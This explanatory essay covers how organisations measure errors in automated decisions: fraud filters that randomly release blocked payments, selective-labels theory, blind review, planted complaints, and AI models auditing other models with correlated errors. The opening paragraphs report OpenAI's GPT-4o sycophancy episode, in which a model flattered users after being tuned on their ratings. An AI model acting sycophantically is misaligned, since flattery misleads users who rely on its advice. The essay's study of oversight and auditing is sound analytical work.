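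By Sunday 27 April, after two days of monitoring that included user feedback, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. User feedback helped expose the fault, although users' ratings had probably helped cause it. OpenAI doesn't say what kind of feedback helped expose it.

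OpenAI said afterwards that it would add tests for sycophancy to its release process and give more weight to testers' impressions. It committed to blocking a release over problems with deception, reliability or personality, even when trials with users look good. It also planned to let some volunteers try certain models early and comment on them directly, and to announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations.

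In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. Long-term satisfaction will be harder to measure, because someone who asks ChatGPT whether to quit a job can rate the answer within seconds but may not know for a year whether the advice was good.

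## Payment fraud filters that release some blocked payments to measure their errors

A payment fraud filter gets no feedback on the payments it blocks, just as Cursor's model gets none on the suggestions it withholds. Cardholders usually dispute the fraudulent payments the filter lets through, but a blocked payment never appears on a statement, so the company running the filter doesn't learn whether the buyer was a thief or the cardholder.

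Some blocked customers complain to the shop. *Transaction risk prevention*, by the online payment processor Stripe, explains that the shop can then add a wrongly blocked payment to an allow list. This stops the filter from blocking future attempts but doesn't retry the payment. The shop also has to know about the mistake, and Primer's *Managing false declines* says new customers will probably abandon the purchase and never come back. There could be many such customers. In an example from Stripe's *Payment fraud detection*, 0.1% of payments are fraudulent and a filter wrongly blocks 1% of legitimate ones. Even if the filter stops all the fraud, it turns away about ten honest customers for every fraudster.

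### Outcomes that depend on the decision

*The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) named this difficulty. Its example is bail, where a court learns whether a defendant would fail to return only if the judge releases the defendant. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes meeting the problem at a company that wanted to compare a model with its loan officers. If an officer had approved a loan that the model would have refused, the repayment record showed who was right, but if the officer had refused the loan, there was no record to check. D'Amour adds that the lender loses money on a bad loan, while a wrongful refusal mostly harms the applicant. A lender that looks only at its own losses therefore has little reason to search for wrongful refusals.

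Lakkaraju and colleagues partly solved this problem by using differences between judges. Some judges release more defendants than others, so the lenient judges' cases provide evidence about people whom a stricter judge would have detained. A filter that applies one threshold to every payment produces no such variation, so replacing many employees with a single model can remove an unplanned source of evidence.

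Learning theorists study the same situation under the name "apple tasting". *Apple tasting* (Long, Helmbold and Littlestone, 2000) models a learner that receives a series of apples and decides whether to accept each one. The learner finds out whether an apple was good only if it accepts the apple. *Apple Tasting* (Raman, Subedi and colleagues, 2023) compares this with a spam filter, which gets little feedback on messages it classifies as spam because users often don't check them.

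The 2000 paper also showed how much the missing feedback can cost. Take a learner that would taste at most *R* rotten apples and discard at most *G* good ones if somebody told it the answer every time. As Raman and colleagues explain, a simple method turns it into a learner that needs feedback only from tasting. Over *T* apples, its expected number of mistakes is at most

*R* + 2 × √(*T* × *G*)

If *R* and *G* are both 10, the limit for a million apples rises from 20 mistakes to about 6,300. This assumes that one of the rules the learner is considering sorts the apples perfectly. Some of the extra mistakes come from tasting apples that look rotten, which the learner has to do occasionally because a wrong rule could otherwise make it discard the same good variety forever. As the number of apples grows, the limit becomes a smaller share of them. For 100 million apples it is about 63,000 mistakes,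 or 0.06%, compared with 0.6% for a million.

The method randomly chooses which suspicious apples to taste. *Deterministic Apple Tasting* has since provided the first widely applicable method that doesn't use randomness. A company still has a good reason to choose at random which blocked payments to release, because the released payments will then resemble the ones it keeps blocking.

### How Stripe measured its wrongful blocks

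Michael Manapat, then a manager at Stripe, explained how the company released some blocked payments to measure its fraud filter's errors in a talk published in 2018, *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*. In his account, a fraud model trained on data from 2013 looked very good, and Stripe began blocking every payment that scored above 50. A year later, a new model trained the same way did much worse. Manapat said that changes in fraudsters' behavior didn't explain such a large drop. The first model had blocked many of the frauds that the second needed as examples. The abstract of another Manapat talk with the same title adds that a new model would also be biased towards the kinds of fraud the old one had missed.

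Manapat solved this by releasing a small random share of the payments that the filter would have blocked, then waiting to see which ones cardholders disputed. Each released payment represents others that stayed blocked, so its weight is the inverse of its chance of release. For example, a payment with a 5% chance of release counts as 20 payments.

Suppose a filter blocks 100,000 payments in a month and the company releases 1% of them at random. Of the 1,000 released payments, 700 turn out to be fraud and 300 are legitimate. Each counts as 100, so the company estimates that 30,000 of the blocked payments, or 30%, were legitimate. The margin of error at 95% confidence is

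1.96 × √(0.3 × 0.7 ÷ 1,000) = 0.028

or about three percentage points. The appeal figures for Medicare Advantage, by comparison, left a range from 9% to 98%.

To get this estimate, the company lets through 700 frauds that it would otherwise have stopped. If each costs a shop $80 in goods and a $15 dispute fee, the measurement costs $66,500. The $15 was Stripe's standard US fee for receiving a dispute in October 2026, according to Chargeflow, which sells software for handling disputes.

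| Payments released | Frauds let through | Cost | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 105 | $9,975 | 7.3 points |
| 1,000 | 700 | $66,500 | 2.8 points |
| 4,000 | 2,800 | $266,000 | 1.4 points |

Halving the margin of error takes four times as many releases. The number of blocked payments hardly affects how many releases are needed, so a company that blocks ten million a month would also need only about 1,000. Manapat imagined a risk team budgeting $10,000 a month for releases, which would pay for about 150 in this example. That is enough to distinguish a filter that is wrong 30% of the time from one that is wrong 10% of the time, but not to detect a change from 30% to 27%.

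The benefit could easily exceed the cost. If shops would have earned $20 from each of the 30,000 wrongly blocked sales in the example, the blocks cost them $600,000 a month, although some of those customers may have paid another way. But shops may have to pay for fraud that a payment processor releases, and the processor should compensate them if they do. Cardholders also have to notice and dispute the fraudulent purchases. A shop that releases payments itself has to watch its total number of disputes, and Primer advises releasing payments only if the shop can stay comfortably below its payment provider's limits.

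An undisputed payment can still be fraudulent. If cardholders overlook one fraud in ten, the 700 disputes represent about 778 frauds, and the true share of wrongful blocks is 22% instead of 30%. That eight-point error is much larger than the three-point margin, and releasing more payments would not reduce it. Waiting longer allows late disputes to be counted, and Manapat waited about 60 days before using the results.

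### Releasing fewer of the obvious frauds

A payment with a score of 51 is much more doubtful than one with a score of 100. Manapat therefore recommended making release more likely near the threshold and very rare at the top. In this version of the example, the company divides the blocked payments into two groups:

| Score | Blocked | Chance of release | Released | Legitimate | Weight | Estimated wrongful blocks |
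|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51–80 | 40,000 | 2% | 800 | 480 | 50 | 24,000 |
| 81–100 | 60,000 | 0.2% | 120 | 12 | 500 | 6,000 |
| Total | 100,000 | | 920 | 492 | | 30,000 |

The estimate is still 30%, but the company lets through 428 frauds instead of 700 and saves almost $26,000. The margin of error grows only from 2.8 to about 3.5 percentage points. An analyst who forgot the weights would conclude that 53% of the blocks were wrong, because doubtful payments are released more often than others.

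Very large weights make the results unstable. Stripe's first graph of its filter's accuracy over time jumped whenever a payment that had a 1-in-10,000 chance of release entered or left the 90-day window, because that payment counted as 10,000 payments. In the example, one legitimate payment with that weight would raise the estimate by ten points.

Repeated attempts by fraudsters also cause problems. If each attempt has a separate 1% chance of release, someone who tries a stolen card ten times has almost a 10% chance of getting through at least once. The error calculation also assumes that attempts are independent, and these aren't. Manapat's answer was to make one random choice for the whole checkout session.

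Stripe could also use the released payments to estimate the effect of raising the threshold from 50 to 62, or to compare any number of new models without trying each one on customers. It isn't clear whether Stripe still uses the method. Its guide to fraud detection recommends using declined-payment data and customer service reports to get an idea of wrongful blocks, and doesn't mention random release.

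### Estimates that avoid releasing fraud

Companies would prefer to learn about blocked payments without paying for fraud. Qu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Stream LLM-Guided Reward Design for Reject-Inference-Aware Reinforcement Learning*, tried this at eBay. Their training data contained 2.06 million payments with known outcomes and 3.91 million blocked payments with unknown outcomes. They trained the filter with a reward formula written by a language model. For blocked payments, the formula relied mainly on the risk score from eBay's newest model, rewarding the filter for blocking payments with high scores and allowing those with low scores.

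At settings that caught 80% to 90% of fraud by value, fraud made up an average of 45.8% of the money the new filter would have blocked, compared with 42.5% for a filter trained only on allowed payments. The researchers could measure this useful improvement only on payments whose outcomes they knew. If eBay's newest model overestimates the risk of fraud from a certain group of customers, the formula will pass that error on to the filter, and the group's blocked payments will never produce the outcomes that would reveal it.

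*SR-Fraud* (Tan, Ma and Zhang, 2026) describes a system, tested on a production payment stream, that gives each payment a risk level from 1 to 5 and normally blocks levels 4 and 5. To decide which level 4 payments it could safely release, the system uses the actual outcomes of similar level 3 payments, which it allowed. This works if the two groups are similar. Tan and colleagues suggest that the system improved most at stopping high-value fraud partly because missed fraud gives it direct evidence, while releases depend on a cautious estimate. Releasing a few level 4 payments at random would test that estimate.

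Insurers have the opposite problem, because they usually learn whether a claim was fraudulent only if they investigate it. According to *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (2025), insurers that always investigate the most suspicious claims can learn the wrong characteristics of fraud. The paper recommends choosing claims at random, giving more suspicious-looking claims a higher chance. This lets an insurer find cases it would otherwise miss without letting extra fraud through, although it will investigate more honest customers.

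### Human review when release would do harm

A platform can't put a random sample of suspected child abuse images back online to check for mistakes, but it can ask people to review a random sample of the posts its software has judged. The reviewers should not see the software's decision or score, because either could influence them. The sample also has to include posts that the software allowed, or the reviewers will know that it removed everything they see. For decisions about benefits or medical care, reviewers also need a way to get facts that the software lacked, for example by phoning the claimant.

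Releasing a blocked payment usually shows whether it was fraudulent, while blind review gives only a second opinion. Reviewers' mistakes distort the measured error rate most when real errors are rare. If 10 of 1,000 removals were wrong, and reviewers catch all 10 but also object to 3% of the correct removals, they will report about 40 errors. More experienced reviewers should therefore check the disputed cases before anyone calculates an error rate.

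Some errors may exist even if reviewers find none. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of finding no errors in *n* random checks is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For 300 checks and an error rate of 1%, that chance is about 5%, so a company that finds no errors in 300 checks can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the limit is roughly 3 ÷ *n*. It assumes that reviewers recognise every error they see. If they recognise only half, the limit is about 2%.

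The rule gives a much looser limit for small groups. If 2% of a platform's posts are in Slovak, a random sample of 300 will contain about six of them. Finding no errors in those six is compatible with an error rate of up to 39% for Slovak. To lower that limit to 1%, the platform would have to check 300 Slovak posts and find no errors, and doing the same for ten languages would take 3,000 checks. Checking 60 posts in each language would take only 600, and would have at least a 95% chance of finding an error in any given language with an error rate above 5%.

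### Planted errors that test the complaint process

An audit of decisions doesn't show whether anyone would act on a complaint, but a company can test this by creating an error on purpose. It might charge a test account twice, then have an employee pose as the customer and complain through the chatbot. Because the company knows what is wrong, it can check whether the complaint reaches a person, whether that person understands it, and whether anyone in billing looks for other customers with the same problem.

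This test measures the chances that a report in the correction channel is received and traced. Suppose a company plants 40 complaints. If 30 reach an employee but only six reach someone who can change the billing software, the company learns that most reports stop between customer service and the engineers. It would still fail the test if it refunded all 40 test accounts without passing the reports on to the engineers.

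The staff who handle the complaints must not know which ones are planted, and the testers should behave like real customers. Some should write badly, use another language or give up after two useless answers. A tester who knows the charge is wrong may persist much longer than a customer who only suspects it. The test also can't show how many real customers would notice the error or bother to report it.

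Planted errors should affect only test accounts and be few enough not to delay real complaints. Regulators could run such tests too, which would make it harder for a company to give its own test accounts special treatment. The experiment in which researchers reported 300 Facebook posts came close to this, but the posts were real, so people could disagree about which ones broke the rules, whereas a planted double charge is known to be an error.

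Planted errors also help with Bainbridge's question of who notices when the alarm stops working. If a company plants one complaint a week and none has reached the engineers for a month, it has good reason to think the channel is broken, even if customers seem happy.

### Whether another AI can do the audits

Human checks are slow and expensive. Another AI model could examine all 100,000 decisions instead of 300 and would catch many of the first model's mistakes, but it can't catch the ones it would make itself.

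Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often models make the same mistakes. In one set of multiple-choice questions answered by 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company agreed more often when wrong, and so did accurate models from different companies. When the researchers used one model to grade the others, it overestimated the accuracy of weaker models because it marked their wrong answers as correct whenever it had chosen the same ones.

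Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for the share of cases that two models both get wrong in the same way. If their error rates are *p*₁ and *p*₂ and the correlation between their errors is *ρ*, then

shared errors = *p*₁ × *p*₂ + *ρ* × √(*p*₁ × (1 − *p*₁) × *p*₂ × (1 − *p*₂))

Suppose an insurer's model wrongly refuses 100 of 1,000 valid claims, and a second model audits its decisions. The example below uses Gorbett and colleagues' average correlations, which are 0.36 for pairs of models from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families. These come from simple classifiers that read the models' internal activity, so the example only illustrates the size of the correlations.

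| Auditor | Auditor's error rate | Correlation | Wrongful refusals it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully independent | 10% | 0 | 10 of 100 |
| Different family | 10% | 0.26 | 33 of 100 |
| Same family | 10% | 0.36 | 42 of 100 |
| Same family, more accurate | 5% | 0.36 | 29 of 100 |

In this example, a more accurate auditor from the same family misses fewer errors than a less accurate one from another family. In the study, using models from different families had little effect. Both classifiers accepted 9.8% of false claims when the models came from the same family and 8.9% when they did not. With another type of classifier, the figure was slightly lower for models from the same family (8.4%) than for models from different families (8.9%).

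Adding more auditors helps less than one might expect. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to judge how pairs of sentences were related, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.391, which gives

effective number of independent votes = 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.2

All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would be expected to produce fewer than one such item. By the same measure, human annotators had 5.8 effective votes. Many of the items were ambiguous, so some of the answers counted as errors were probably reasonable readings. But *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found a similar pattern with legal questions. Models that answered a question wrongly chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average, and a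 majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

A company can learn more from the models' disagreements by having a person review them than by taking a vote. At least one of the 15 models answered correctly on 98.4% of the Colombian questions, so a lawyer who reviewed every question on which the models disagreed could have corrected nearly all the errors. This could take a lot of work, since Kohli's nine judges were unanimous on only 319 of 1,000 items, which would have left 681 for people to review. Reviewers still wouldn't have seen the 29 items on which the judges unanimously chose the same wrong answer.

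Some errors that two models share can be detected without knowing the right answer, because the models contradict themselves. Gorbett and colleagues ask two models about a statement and its opposite, for example that 61 is below 72 and that it is above 72. If both models label both statements true, they share an error. An insurer could similarly ask two models whether a claim meets its rules and, separately, whether it fails to meet them. But this test misses errors when both models consistently give the same wrong answer, and Gorbett and colleagues found that many shared errors were of that kind.

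These studies mostly used short questions with fixed answers, and the models in the studies by Kim and Kohli are older than today's best. An auditor with better information could do much more. If the first model is given only an insurance form and the auditor also gets the hospital's records, their errors may overlap less. That would be a reason to give the auditor new evidence, as a human reviewer gets by phoning the patient, instead of just choosing a model from another company.

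The insurer can estimate how many errors its AI auditor misses by having people check a random sample of the decisions it approved. Suppose the auditor approves 9,500 decisions and people check 300 of them. If they find 15 errors, the auditor has probably missed about 475 in total. If they find none, it has probably missed fewer than 95. Kohli cites a proof by Dorner and colleagues that limits how far AI can reduce this checking. When the auditor is no more capable than the model it checks, no statistical correction can cut the number of correct answers needed from people or other reliable sources by more than half.
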